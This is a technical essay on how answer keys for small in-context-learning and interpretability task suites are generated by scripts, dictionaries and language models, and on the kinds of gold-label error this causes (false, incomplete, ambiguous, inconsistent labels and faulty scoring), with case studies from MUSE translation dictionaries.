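# Automatically generated answer keys in small interpretability and capability test suites

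## How small task suites get their answer keys from scripts and tools

A task suite is a set of small tasks that researchers use together to test a language model or a claim about how such a model works. Each task is a list of input–output pairs. For example, one task may pair verbs with their past tenses, and another may pair countries with their capitals. An item's gold label is the answer recorded as correct for it, and a task's gold labels together form its answer key. A script compares the model's output with the key and counts the matches.

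Researchers often get these answer keys by running a script over a dictionary file or a knowledge base, copying a list from GitHub, or asking another language model. In many cases nobody reads the result afterwards. This does no harm for pairs like *go → went*. But some lists contain thousands of pairs, and a model can lose a point for an answer that any competent speaker would accept, either because the label is wrong or because the key holds only one of several good answers.

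Many of the tasks also have very few items, so each item has a large effect on the score. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), a study of the order in which models acquire skills, includes tasks of 26, 20 and even 10 items. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) uses 12 tasks with 60 to 95 pairs each. In *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos* (2026), some of the tasks on single letters leave only 12 queries for the test, so each is worth about eight percentage points.

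### Testing a model with examples in the prompt

Most of these suites test in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt without further training. The experimenter writes a few solved pairs and then an unsolved one, without mentioning the past tense: *go → went, see → saw, take →*. If the model continues with *took*, it has inferred the rule from the pairs and applied it to a new verb. The same format works for translation or capitals with a different list of pairs, so one script can run forty tasks.

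The script scores the model's answers against the gold labels. The gold labels in the solved pairs are also the only instructions the model gets.

Single-word answers are convenient for studying a model's internals. A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and at each step assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If the answer is one token long, the outcome of an experiment is a single number, such as the probability of *took* right after the last arrow. Researchers can change something inside the model and see whether that number rises or falls. If the answer were a paragraph, someone would first have to judge whether it was right.

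### Activation patching and task vectors

The models are transformers, which give each token a vector of numbers called its hidden state. A stack of layers updates this vector, one layer after another. Components called attention heads carry information between positions, so by the middle of the stack the hidden state at the last arrow can contain information from all the tokens before it.

Activation patching is a way to find out which traces affect a model's output. The experimenter runs the model on one prompt and saves an internal activation, such as the hidden state at one position after layer 14. The experimenter then runs the model on a different prompt, replaces the corresponding activation with the saved one, and lets the remaining layers finish. If the output shifts towards what would be appropriate for the first prompt, the saved activation carried information that caused the shift.

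Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used patching to ask whether a model compresses its example pairs into one vector. Their procedure goes like this:

1. Write a prompt of solved pairs and end it with a dummy query, a word that has nothing to do with the item under test, followed by an arrow.
2. Run the model and save the hidden state at that last arrow after layer *L*. This is the task vector.
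3. Start a new run on a prompt that holds only the real query and an arrow, with no examples at all. At layer *L*, overwrite the arrow's hidden state with the task vector.
4. Read off the next token and compare it with the gold label.

The team used a dummy query because the arrow can draw on whatever word comes before it. If that word were the real query, the saved vector might already contain the answer, and the experiment would show nothing about the task. Blocking attention to the query instead worked poorly. To choose *L*, the team tried each layer and kept the one with the best accuracy on a development set, a batch of items held back for such choices. They then compared the patched run with an ordinary run that had the examples and a bare run that had neither examples nor vector. The patched runs kept roughly 80–90% of the ordinary accuracy. The experiment therefore uses the answer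 key to supply the examples, help choose the layer, and score the results.

### Function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for something similar but built it out of individual attention heads. For each task they ran the model on 100 prompts with ten solved pairs each and averaged the output of every head at the last token. Next they took prompts in which they had shuffled the answers among the examples, so that the pairs no longer taught anything. Into such a prompt they patched the average output of one head at a time, and measured how far the probability of the gold label recovered:

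$$\text{CIE}(a) = f(\tilde{p} \mid a := \bar{a}^{t})[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y]$$

Here $\tilde{p}$ is the shuffled prompt, $a$ the output of one head, $\bar{a}^{t}$ its average over good prompts for task $t$, and $f(\cdot)[y]$ the probability that the model gives to the gold label $y$. CIE stands for causal indirect effect. Averaging it over prompts and tasks gives one score per head. In GPT-J, a model with 28 layers of 16 heads, the team kept the ten highest-scoring heads; in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 they kept a hundred. The function vector for a task is the sum of those heads' averages:

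$$v_t = \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}^{t}$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of chosen heads. To test it, they added $v_t$ to the hidden state at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way up the stack.

A task vector is a whole hidden state from one prompt that replaces the existing hidden state, while a function vector is a sum of average outputs from a few heads, chosen by the experimenter for their causal effect, that is added to the existing state. The function-vector procedure also depends more on the answer key. Every CIE value is a change in the probability of a gold label. The averages come only from prompts where the model ranked the gold label first, and the main accuracy figures cover only queries that the model answered "correctly" with ten examples. Todd and colleagues reran the GPT-J tests without this correctness filter on the test queries and found much the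 same results.

### Where the answers came from

Hendel and colleagues used 18 tasks. Six of them concern letters and lists (the next letter of the alphabet, the last item of *a, b, c*). A program generated both the questions and the answers for these six, so the answers are unlikely to be wrong unless the program had a bug.

For the four translation tasks, between English and French and between English and Spanish in each direction, they took the most frequent words of the source language from a GitHub list and translated them with nltk, an open-source Python package for language processing. They translated each word on its own, without a sentence to show which sense was meant. The past tenses and gerunds came from a GitHub list of English conjugations, which they parsed by script. The plurals came from a repository called *irregular-plurals*, and the antonyms from another repository. For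 the four knowledge tasks (a country's capital, a person's native language, a place's continent, and the religion of a person or place), they used CounterFact, a dataset that Meng and colleagues published in 2022 for experiments on editing facts inside models. For that purpose, it includes deliberately false statements alongside true ones.

Hendel and colleagues released the lists and the code that made them, so anyone can inspect or regenerate them. They don't mention anyone reading the pairs. Their overview of the tasks contains errors, such as giving *hola → hello* as the example for English to Spanish, but errors in the overview prove nothing about the data.

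Todd and colleagues assembled more than 40 tasks from a wider mix of sources. Their English–French, English–German and English–Spanish pairs come from the MUSE dictionaries, released by Conneau and colleagues in 2017. Todd and colleagues merged the training and test portions and removed cognates, presumably because a model could copy such a word and appear to have translated it. Antonyms and synonyms come from a 2017 research dataset by Nguyen and colleagues, and several lists on people, landmarks and products come from earlier work by Hernandez and colleagues. For a number of tasks, ChatGPT supplied both the questions and the answers. For example, it listed countries and then their capitals, and verbs and then their past tenses.

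ChatGPT tended to list national parks that do not exist, so the team checked that list by hand for factual accuracy. They also corrected the past tenses by hand. They mention no such check for the capitals or currencies, which ChatGPT also generated.

| Task family | Source in Hendel and colleagues (no hand check described for any) | Source in Todd and colleagues | Hand check in Todd and colleagues |
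|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, lists, capitalisation | Program | Simple rules, some applied to words from ChatGPT | None described |
| Translation | Frequent words put through nltk | MUSE dictionaries; GPT-4 where these gave several answers | Apparently, of GPT-4's choices |
| Verb forms | GitHub conjugation list | ChatGPT | Yes, with corrections |
| Plurals | GitHub list of irregular plurals | Own list, method not described | None described |
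| Antonyms (and synonyms in the larger suite) | GitHub list | Dataset by Nguyen and colleagues; GPT-4 where it gave several answers | Yes, of GPT-4's choices |
| Capitals | CounterFact | ChatGPT | None described |
| Currencies | Not in the suite | ChatGPT | None described |
| National parks | Not in the suite | Wikipedia for US parks; ChatGPT for a worldwide list | Yes, of the worldwide list |
| Other facts about people, places and products | CounterFact | Lists by Hernandez and colleagues | None described |

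The missing check on capitals may not matter much, since listing 197 well-known facts is a very easy task for ChatGPT. But the key used to mark other language models came from a language model, so if both learned the same error from the web, that error is marked correct.

### One question, one answer, one token

Some of the source lists gave several correct answers for the same word. The antonym data listed both *difficult* and *complex* for *simple*, and the Spanish dictionary listed both *respuesta* (the noun) and *contestar* (the verb) for *answer*. Scoring required one target per item, so Todd and colleagues prompted GPT-4 with ten examples and kept an answer after verifying it by hand. They handled the translations "in a similar manner", which presumably includes verification by hand.

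A check of that sort can establish that the surviving answer is good, but it doesn't restore the answer that was dropped. If the key keeps only *difficult*, a model that answers *complex* scores zero on that item, even though *complex* would have been correct under the original dataset.

For another group of tasks, which ask the model to pick out a person, place or organisation from a sentence, the same team used sentences from an older benchmark, CoNLL-2003. They kept only sentences with exactly one name of the relevant kind, because several names could mean several correct answers. This leaves fewer items, but it removes ambiguous questions and ensures that the key includes every correct answer. The same filter is much harder to apply to word translation, because a list of English words with exactly one French translation each would be short and unusual.

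When a gold label breaks into several tokens, Todd and colleagues use only the first as the target. This first-token scoring is both lenient and strict. Suppose a model's tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, splits *contestar* into *contest* and *ar*. Any output that begins with *contest* then counts as right, while *respuesta* still counts as wrong. For antonyms and synonyms, the team avoided the problem by keeping only pairs in which both words are single tokens, which left 2,398 and 2,881 pairs, respectively. Hendel and colleagues restricted their whole study to single-token outputs.

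Filtering by token can keep different words for different models because their tokenizers differ. *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos* keeps a translation or grammar pair only if its answer is one token for the model under test, which shrinks some of the tasks. For most tasks, Nadaf instead lets the model write up to five tokens and searches them for the gold label. This removes the guesswork about word beginnings, but the method still depends on which word is in the key.

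### Why researchers automate

The most obvious reason to use scripts and tools for answer keys is to save time. The three translation lists of Todd and colleagues contain 15,059 pairs in total. At ten seconds a pair, a reader fluent in all four languages would need about 42 hours to go through them, and they cover only three of more than forty tasks.

The number of tasks also matters because the claims are general. Arguing that a handful of heads carries the task in many different cases requires many different tasks, and a long list of pairs for each one helps. A prompt with ten examples and a query uses eleven pairs, so a hundred such prompts use 1,100, and even the 197 capitals have to be reused several times.

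Scripts also give control over format. They can drop duplicates and cognates, enforce the single-token rule, and print every pair with the same spacing and arrow. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) uses 21 datasets of 50 prompts each, which would be tedious to write by hand while varying only the format. The datasets cover seven concepts, including antonyms, past tenses and plurals, each in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in French or Spanish, and multiple choice. The pairs come from either earlier work or OpenAI's GPT-4o.

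Another reason for not reading the key carefully, mostly unstated, is probably that people who study mechanisms tend to compare two runs on the same items, with and without a vector. They expect a wrong label to hurt both runs equally, though it may not, so reading the key carefully seems like a poor use of a week.

### The lists outlive the models

Researchers tried these methods in 2023 on GPT-J and the first LLaMA models. Those models are now outdated, but the task lists are still used.

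Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, followed the settings of Hendel and colleagues and went from 18 tasks to 33. They added Italian, reversed several tasks (*went → go*), and built eight "bijection" tasks that mix both directions in one prompt, as in *a → A, B → b, c → C, D →*. They describe no new check of the pairs. Each entry now matters more, because *go* and *went* are used in three tasks. The bijection tasks also need a stricter key, in which every word has exactly one partner in each direction. Upper and lower case letters meet that condition, but translation pairs, which are used in three of the eight bijection tasks, meet it only if someone has first removed all the alternative translations.

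Other studies reuse the lists of Todd and colleagues. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) cites them as the source of its capitals, parks and past tenses, and takes its French pairs from Conneau and colleagues. It also adds deliberately ambiguous pairs such as *menu → menu*, which fit both copying and translating. The 2023 cognate filter was meant to remove such pairs, so the two suites made opposite selections from the same dictionaries. Nadaf's battery also has antonyms, capitals, English–Spanish pairs and past tenses, which shows that at least the types of task have become standard.

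The list of English plurals may have passed through the longest chain of sources. *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* (2026) uses 739 English–French pairs and 173 plurals, and credits both to "Dong et al.", apparently the team behind the 33 tasks. The plurals include common words, such as *foot → feet* and *bacterium → bacteria*, but also *seminoma → seminomata*. A seminoma is a tumour of the testis, and hardly anyone writing a test of English plurals by hand would think of it. A scraped list of irregular forms could easily include it, so the most likely origin is the GitHub repository that Hendel and colleagues used in 2023. Of the 173 pairs, 128 are used for testing and 32 for validation, which leaves 13 to serve as examples. If a prompt uses five examples drawn at random from those 13, each pair has more than a one-in-three chance of appearing.

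## What makes a gold label wrong

*Seminoma* has two correct plurals, *seminomata* and *seminomas*. If a key lists only *seminomata*, a model that answers *seminomas* loses the point even though the key contains nothing false. For an input $x$ in a prompt $p$, let $A(x,p)$ be the set of acceptable answers, meaning all those a competent judge would accept. Let $K(x)$ be the set of answers in the key, usually just one. The key is correct for that item if every answer in $K(x)$ is also in $A(x,p)$, and complete if the two sets are equal.

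The definition should include the prompt because a word such as *cat* has no right answer on its own. The answer is *cats* after *dog → dogs* and *chat* after *dog → chien*. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) uses much the same definition to audit nine benchmarks that test whether models can apply written rules to cases. It defines the target as the set of responses supported by the inputs, including any worked examples in the prompt.

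### Six kinds of fault

A label is false if no competent judge would accept it. In one arithmetic problem from *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), Jake brings 6 balloons to a park and buys 3 more there. The question is how many he brought, and the answer key has 9. In a list of capitals, *Australia → Sydney* would be the same kind of mistake. People rarely dispute such errors once they notice them, but a reader who sees the label first may accept it without checking. *KLEAR* (2026), which transforms Korean test questions and has a language model audit the results, therefore instructs the model to solve each item before considering the proposed answer.

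An incomplete key gives a right answer but leaves out others. For example, a key that lists only *difficult* as the opposite of *simple* leaves out *complex*. In *Lost in Evaluation* (2019), Kementchedjhieva, Hartmann and Søgaard found many such gaps in the MUSE dictionaries. The Bulgarian key for *bench* has *peyka* but not its synonym *skameyka*. Todd and colleagues later took their translation pairs from these dictionaries. Keys for factual questions can also be incomplete. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023) uses a list with one colour per fruit, although many fruits come in several.

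An undetermined input leaves open which answer is right, so finding that an input is undetermined doesn't establish what its label should have been. For example, the French for *bat* is *chauve-souris* if the bat is an animal and *batte* if it is for hitting balls, so a judge would have to ask which was meant before marking the translation. This differs from a question with several right answers, such as the opposite of *simple*, where a judge would accept both *difficult* and *complex*. The auditing rules in *KLEAR* also separate these cases. If an option is undecidable only because the question is ambiguous, the auditor records a fault in the question and not in the answers.

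Some pairs are correct but don't test the ability in the task's name. A German dictionary may list *Obama → Obama*, which a model can get right by copying. Kementchedjhieva and colleagues argue that proper names refer to things but have no lexical meaning to translate. They also have evidence that names test something else. When they replaced word vectors trained on Wikipedia with vectors trained on other text, a German–English translation system's precision fell from 69% to 64% on common nouns and from 83% to 38% on names. The cognate filter that Todd and colleagues used should remove most names of this sort.

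A key is inconsistent if each label is defensible alone but no single standard produces all of them. The plainest case is one input with two labels in separate entries, such as *answer → respuesta* and *answer → contestar*. A model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt must miss one. If $n_g$ entries share an input and the most common label among them appears $m_g$ times, the model must miss at least

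$$\sum_g (n_g - m_g)$$

entries. Xiao and Cai computed this bound for a test of whether a record of actions breaks a policy, and got 61 unavoidable misses among 143 entries with conflicting labels. Inconsistency can also be subtler. In the Bulgarian examples from *Lost in Evaluation*, the key for *bench* includes the form that means "the bench", but the key for *joke* has no form for "the joke".

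Finally, a label can be right while the scoring rule grades answers incorrectly. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) reports that in one list of people and their universities, 29 of the 69 universities begin with the word "University". First-token scoring gives a model the point for that word alone, even if the model would go on to name the wrong university. The problem is worse for presidents' birth years, because the tokenizer of the LLaMA models splits numbers into digits and every year on the list begins with 1. Scoring rules can also be too strict. A plain string comparison rejects *Yaounde* for *Yaoundé* and *paris* for *Paris*. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic grader that gave no credit for $P/(3\sqrt{6})$, although it equals the key's answer, $\sqrt{6}P/18$.

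Older classifications cover fewer kinds of error. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) showed each suspect item to five paid workers, along with the recorded label and an alternative. It then sorted the errors into four groups, according to whether most workers chose the alternative, most chose both labels, most chose neither, or there was no majority. That works for false and incomplete labels, but someone who looks at one item at a time can't see that it conflicts with another item or that the scoring script has a bug.

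### Hard cases

The past tense of *read* is *read*, so the label is true and complete, even if the written input is taken as a past tense already. The item distinguishes a model that has learned the verb from one that adds *-ed* to everything, but not from one that copies its input. Whether it is off target therefore depends on which wrong strategy the experimenter needs to rule out. In a task-vector experiment, the bare run has no examples, and a model with no indication of the task may well repeat the word, so *read* is a poor item for that comparison.

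Verbs cause a different problem in Dong and colleagues' two-way tasks (*go ↔ went*). *Found* is both the past tense of *find* and a present tense whose past is *founded*. If a list contained both verbs, *found* would have two correct labels, *find* and *founded*, and the model could not work out from examples of other verbs which one is in the key.

Capital-city labels are ambiguous when a country's constitutional capital is not its seat of government. Bolivia's constitution names Sucre as the capital, but the president and parliament sit in La Paz. If the prompt shows only pairs like *France → Paris*, a fair judge would probably accept either city, so a key that lists only one is incomplete. If the task is explicitly about constitutional capitals, the key could list Sucre alone. No single definition of "capital" justifies using both *Bolivia → La Paz* and *Netherlands → Amsterdam*. The first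 label gives the seat of government, while the second gives the constitutional capital, since the Dutch government sits in The Hague.

Hendel and colleagues define one of their tasks as giving the previous letter of the alphabet, but they don't say what the answer should be for *a*. In the ordinary alphabet nothing precedes *a*, so any label would be false. Todd and colleagues treat the alphabet as a circle and include the pair *a → z*, and *z* is the only right answer if one accepts that convention.

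### When a convention makes a label right

There is a good case for letting the people who build a test choose conventions such as *dreamed* or *dreamt*, and British or American spelling. A list with one answer per item has to settle on one form, and inferring such choices from examples is a large part of in-context learning. On this view, a label is correct if it follows from the convention, and the convention is fair if the task states it or the examples show it.

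Two of the audits accept an unstated convention if a careful reader could work it out. Xiao and Cai look at the examples in the prompt before they call an item undetermined. Ansari and colleagues blame the benchmark for a missing assumption only if the answer depends on it and a reader can't infer it unambiguously from the problem.

The defence works for British spelling, at least if the prompt includes a word like *colour*, but it fails for the letter *a*. Of the 26 pairs of a letter and its predecessor, only *a → z* shows that the alphabet wraps around. When *a* is the query, all the other pairs, such as *b → a* and *m → l*, are correct whether the alphabet is a line or a circle. Todd and colleagues' list also covers days and months, so the prompt might include *January → December*, but this is a weak hint because months, unlike letters, actually repeat.

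Even a learnable convention may not appear in a given prompt. If one pair in ten shows it, five examples drawn at random from a long list will include such a pair only about 41% of the time ($1 - 0.9^5$). Todd and colleagues also test their function vectors on queries with no examples, where only the vector can convey the convention. If the model then fails on *a*, the vector may have failed to convey the task, or it may have conveyed everything except that the alphabet is circular.

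Other choices in a key don't follow a convention that a model could learn. Nothing about *hot → cold* or *big → small* indicates that the opposite of *simple* should be *difficult* rather than *complex*. Someone, or GPT-4, picked a word for that item, and the choice doesn't help predict the next answer. Kementchedjhieva and colleagues concluded something similar about the missing Bulgarian word forms. The dictionary covered some words more fully than others, so the gaps looked accidental rather than the result of a policy of listing only basic forms.

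Even when a convention makes a label correct, it may not make the task's name accurate. Examples such as *go → goed* and *take → taked* would teach a clear rule, and *see → seed* would be correct under it. A high score would show that the model can learn the rule, but it wouldn't measure knowledge of English past tenses.

### Facts that are true by stipulation

With counterfactual facts, the label is false on purpose. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), which introduced the CounterFact dataset, gives the example of Pierre Curie, a physicist, whose area of work becomes medicine. After changing the model's weights to insert this claim, the experimenters check whether

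$$P[o^*] > P[o^c],$$

where $o^*$ is the stipulated answer (*medicine*) and $o^c$ the real one (*physics*).

*Medicine* is the gold label only because the experimenters stipulated it. The label is true only given that stipulation, so the definition of an acceptable answer has to include the stipulation as well as the prompt. The stipulated label can hardly be mistaken, but the comparison still depends on *physics* being right and *medicine* being wrong before the edit.

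It also matters whether the new answer replaces the old one. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) separates relations with a single answer, such as date of birth, from relations with several, such as siblings or occupations. Adding a sibling doesn't remove the others, and the paper's tests check that the model retains them. Similarly, a scientist can work in two fields, so the claim that Curie worked in medicine doesn't by itself make *physics* false. But under the inequality, the edit fails if the model still assigns *physics* the higher probability.

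Labels for the consequences of a stipulation are harder to get right. Cohen and colleagues wrote logical rules for each relation and used them to generate labels for facts that should change. For instance, if Jack Depp is the son of Johnny Depp, then Lily-Rose Depp is his sister. Such a label is right if the stipulation holds and the rest of the knowledge base stays the same. That assumption is often reasonable. If Rome is in France, so is the Colosseum. But Cohen and colleagues also say the language spoken in Rome would change, and I don't think that follows, since borders can move without the inhabitants switching languages.

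Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, argue that in many cases nobody knows what the label should be. Suppose a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. They could both be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. The philosopher David Lewis proposed choosing the possible world most similar to the actual one, but it is often unclear which world that is. Editing datasets make this worse by supplying a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in London" with no source or surrounding conversation. In the terms used above, questions about the consequences are often undetermined, so a script that fills in *American* as the pair's nationality is making up the label.

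Hase and colleagues avoid this problem by building a simplified world from Wikidata facts. They fit a statistical model to the same data that the language model is trained on and compute exactly how probable each related fact should be after an edit. The gold label is then a probability instead of a word. However, the method applies only to small models trained from scratch on artificial sentences, not to the models that people want to edit.

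### Random and systematic error

Someone who types out 300 answers will make a few random errors, and an error on one item is little reason to expect another on the next. Systematic error depends on some property of the item, so it recurs wherever that property does. A script applies one rule to the whole list, so if the rule is wrong for one kind of item, it mislabels every item of that kind.

Xiao and Cai found a clear example in a benchmark about tax returns, where a program computed the answer key. On the tax form, the filer must subtract one line from another and enter zero if the result is zero or less. The program did the subtraction but didn't replace negative results with zero. On one return it carried forward −1,090 instead of 0, and the key recorded a refund of $387 for a taxpayer who owed $703. Fixing the program changed 27 of the 300 answers, all for returns on which the subtraction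 came out negative. Errors from careless typing would be scattered across the list.

File conversion can do the same kind of damage. Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, came across a multiple-choice question in which fractions had turned into dates. Scoring scripts repeat their mistakes too. One script that Xiao and Cai examined deletes decimal points before it reads a number, so an answer of $259,487.13 becomes 25,948,713 and fails against a label of $259,487. The same script accepts an answer $p$ for a label $r$ if

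$$\left|\frac{p}{r+0.1} - 1\right| < 0.1.$$

If the correct amount is zero, only values between 0.09 and 0.11 pass the check. The script extracts whole numbers, so no answer to those items could pass.

*What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) notes that having several people label each item largely takes care of mistaken annotations, which makes sense if they make mistakes on different items. Rerunning a script doesn't correct its mistakes in this way. When Xiao and Cai reran the code behind a bankruptcy benchmark, they got the published amounts again, including the ones that contradicted other parts of the key.

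Systematic errors are easier to correct than isolated ones, because once the faulty rule is found, all the affected items can be fixed together. But they are a bigger problem in tests of in-context learning, where the key supplies the examples as well as the answers. If all ten example pairs contain the same mistake, the model may well learn it as a rule, and the script then marks the same mistake as correct in the model's answers. A single wrong pair among ten is unlikely to have this effect.

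## Translation pairs taken from dictionaries

A script that translates single words needs a rule for choosing a meaning and another for choosing among the foreign words with that meaning. Hendel and colleagues used nltk, while Todd and colleagues used the MUSE dictionaries, which Facebook produced with a translation tool.

### Looking words up in WordNet

nltk is not a translation program, so the lookup presumably went through WordNet, a database that sorts English words into sets of synonyms, one set per meaning. Research groups have made versions for other languages, mostly by taking the English sets and attaching foreign words to them. NLTK's *Sample usage for wordnet*, the official guide, has all the commands that a script needs:

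1. Look up the English word. *Dog* belongs to eight sets. The animal comes first, and the others include a scoundrel, a frankfurter and the verb "to chase".
2. Choose a set, most simply the first.
3. Request the words that another language attaches to that set. For the animal, Italian has *Canis_familiaris* and *cane*.
4. Choose one of these words, again most simply the first, and add the pair to the list.

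A script that makes the simplest choices gives *Canis_familiaris* as the Italian for *dog*. Hendel and colleagues used French and Spanish, so their answer key doesn't include this pair, and their paper doesn't give their script's rules. But any such script has to choose from similar lists of candidate translations.

Taking the first meaning works fairly well for English words, because WordNet tends to put common meanings first. The guide shows a count of 61 for the first meaning of *eat*, 13 for the second, and zero for the last three. Taking the first foreign word is riskier. The guide prints the Italian words for the animal and the Japanese words for *spy* in their stored order, and both lists are sorted by character, with capitals before lowercase letters. If the Spanish words are sorted the same way, the list for a motor car begins with *auto*, followed by *automóvil*, *carro* and *coche*,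 and the script would record *car → auto*. That translation is correct, but a model would lose the point for answering *coche*, the usual word in Spain, or *carro*, common in Latin America.

The order of meanings is less helpful in the other direction. The French word *Londres* belongs to three sets, which represent the United Kingdom, the city, and the writer Jack London, in that order. A script that takes the first set and its first English word would translate *Londres* as *United_Kingdom*.

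Lists of frequent words cause two more problems. WordNet covers only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, so it has no entry for the pronoun *he*, and a lookup returns helium (symbol He) instead. The lookup also reduces English words to their base forms, so a search for *denied* returns the meanings of *deny*, which are listed in Spanish under infinitives such as *negar*. The pair *denied → negar* would be wrong, because the Spanish for *denied* is *negó* or *negado*.

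Hendel and colleagues kept only single-token answers, which would remove *United_Kingdom* and *Canis_familiaris* but probably not *auto*. Rerunning the lookup may not reproduce their pairs, because an NLTK update switched to a new release of the multilingual data, which has two separate sources for Italian.

Hendel and colleagues report no error rate for the translation pairs, but their scores are a clue. With examples in the prompt, the LLaMA models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters averaged 81.5%, 81.5% and 82.5% on the four translation tasks, while the past-tense score rose from 92% to 100% over the same range of sizes. The models may have reached the scoring ceiling for translation, which is the highest score the answer key allows when all of a model's answers are acceptable, or the larger models may have been no better at translating. Someone would have to read the missed items to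 tell which. The scores move in steps of two points, so each task probably had only 50 test queries, and a difference of a few points means little.

### Dictionaries from a translation tool

*MUSE* includes 110 dictionaries made with an in-house translation tool, without manual cleanup, and describes them as handling words with several meanings well. The standard version has 5,000 source words for training and another 1,500 for testing, many of them with several translations. *Aligning Word Vectors on Low-Resource Languages with Wiktionary* (Izbicki, 2022) puts the test words at frequency ranks 5,000 to 6,500.

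In some languages the resulting pairs are very poor. Choe, Park and Kim (2019) found in *word2word* that 80% of the 1,500 English–Vietnamese test pairs were the same word twice, such as *crimson → crimson* and *Randall → Randall*. Izbicki prints the last ten Thai test entries, and six are in Latin letters, including *getparent*, a fragment of JavaScript. SEACrowd, a project that collects data for Southeast Asian languages, distributes the Thai and Vietnamese dictionaries, still described as "ground-truth".

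Todd and colleagues used only French, German and Spanish. Translation tools have far more text to learn from in those languages than in Vietnamese, so the Vietnamese figure is weak evidence about their key. The closest evidence is the 2019 audit by Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, which covered German in full, only the proper names in Spanish, and no French.

### The 2019 audit

Kementchedjhieva and colleagues examined the test dictionaries that pair English with German, Danish, Bulgarian, Arabic and Hindi. A program first tagged each English word with its part of speech. Language researchers who knew the other language then corrected the tags by looking at both words in the pair. They also marked a pair as invalid if the source wasn't a word in either language or the target wasn't a translation of it. Each annotator went through more than 2,000 pairs, and the work took over 40 hours in total.

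On average, 24.9% of the entries in the dictionaries into English were proper nouns and 49.6% were common nouns. Verbs made up about an eighth, as did adjectives and adverbs together. The share of proper nouns depends partly on an instruction that annotators tag a pair of identical words as a proper noun unless it was a real cognate or a loanword. For instance, *tea → tea* in a Spanish dictionary counted as a proper noun because the word could be part of a brand name like "Lipton Iced Tea". A simpler explanation is that the tool failed to translate the word, so the 24.9% probably includes some failed translations.

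The team later removed about a quarter of each dictionary, but the annotators had marked less than 1% of the removed entries as invalid, which is fewer than four per 1,500 dictionary words. False labels may be more common than that, because the annotators' main job was to tag parts of speech and the rule about identical pairs put the most likely errors in another category.

The names affected the scores unevenly. The systems in the audit represent words as vectors, map the vectors of two languages into a common space, and translate a word by finding its nearest neighbour there. The German and Danish dictionaries shared 279 name pairs. One system, RCSLS, got 89% of them right in German and 51% in Danish. Kementchedjhieva and colleagues suspect that this is because the German Wikipedia (2.3 million articles) overlaps more with the English one than the Danish Wikipedia (0.2 million) does. If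 so, the score for names mostly measures how similar two Wikipedias are.

The team then removed the names and invalid pairs and compared five systems again. The table shows how far RCSLS leads the supervised version of VecMap, its closest rival overall, when translating from English. The lead is in percentage points of precision, the share of words for which the system's first choice is in the key.

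| From English into | Lead of RCSLS on the original test | Lead after the clean-up |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish (only names removed) | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| German | 4.3 | 6.5 |
| Danish | −2.7 | 0.2 |
| Bulgarian | 2.9 | 6.7 |
| Hindi | −2.8 | −1.2 |
| Arabic | −1.3 | 1.8 |

The clean-up raised RCSLS's average lead from 0.6 to 2.9 points and changed which system looks better in Arabic. Kementchedjhieva and colleagues summarise the change as a lead that grew from 3.4% to 17.2%, but RCSLS doesn't lead by 17 points in any of these languages. The published figures look like sums over the dictionaries, since the six differences add up to about 3.5 points before the clean-up and 17.6 after it.

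### Missing word forms and synonyms

With the names removed, RCSLS still led VecMap by 6.7 points in Bulgarian, and Kementchedjhieva and colleagues checked by hand whether the lead was real. Of the 1,125 English words in the cleaned dictionary, RCSLS alone matched the key on 125 and VecMap alone on 50. The difference of 75 words accounts for the 6.7-point lead.

For 54% of the 125 words, VecMap's answer was a valid translation in a form that the key didn't list. Bulgarian adjectives and participles change with gender, and nouns take an ending for "the". For *remembered*, for example, the key had the masculine *zapomnen* and VecMap gave the feminine *zapomnena*. In another 19% of cases, the key lacked a synonym or a whole meaning. For *hide*, it had only a noun meaning "hiding", so VecMap's answer, a form of the verb, was marked wrong. In the remaining 27%, RCSLS really was better, as when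 VecMap translated *depot* as "train station".

Among the 50 words on which VecMap seemed to win, half of the RCSLS answers were real mistakes, such as "cottage" for *pond*. Kementchedjhieva and colleagues put the corrected lead at 0.1%, but the formula they print gives a larger figure:

$$\frac{0.27 \times 125 - 0.50 \times 50}{1125} = \frac{8.75}{1125} \approx 0.8\%$$

On either figure, most of the lead disappears. RCSLS was really better on about 34 words and VecMap on 25, a difference that could easily be chance. The original counts of 125 and 50 would have passed any significance test, because such tests allow only for random error and the gaps in the key consistently favoured RCSLS. It tended to give dictionary forms (masculine, singular, without "the"), which the key was most likely to include.

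The check covered only the words on which the two systems scored differently. A quicker look at words marked wrong for both systems found the same problem. For example, both translated *armies* as "the armies", and neither received a point. The absolute scores were therefore also too low.

German seems to have similar gaps. Kementchedjhieva and colleagues report "very similar results" from a manual analysis of English–German but don't give counts. They also tried adding missing word forms automatically from published inflection tables. This cut the RCSLS lead from 6.5 to 4.9 points in German but only from 6.7 to 6.5 in Bulgarian, where the tables supplied just 240 new forms.

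### A check of Chinese

Shi, Zettlemoyer and Wang (2021) ran a similar check on Chinese–English in *Bilingual Lexicon Induction via Unsupervised Bitext Construction and Word Alignment*. Their system collects pairs of sentences that seem to mean the same thing, works out which words correspond, and builds a dictionary from the matches. They randomly sampled 20 entries that the MUSE-based key marked as wrong for this system and 20 for VecMap.

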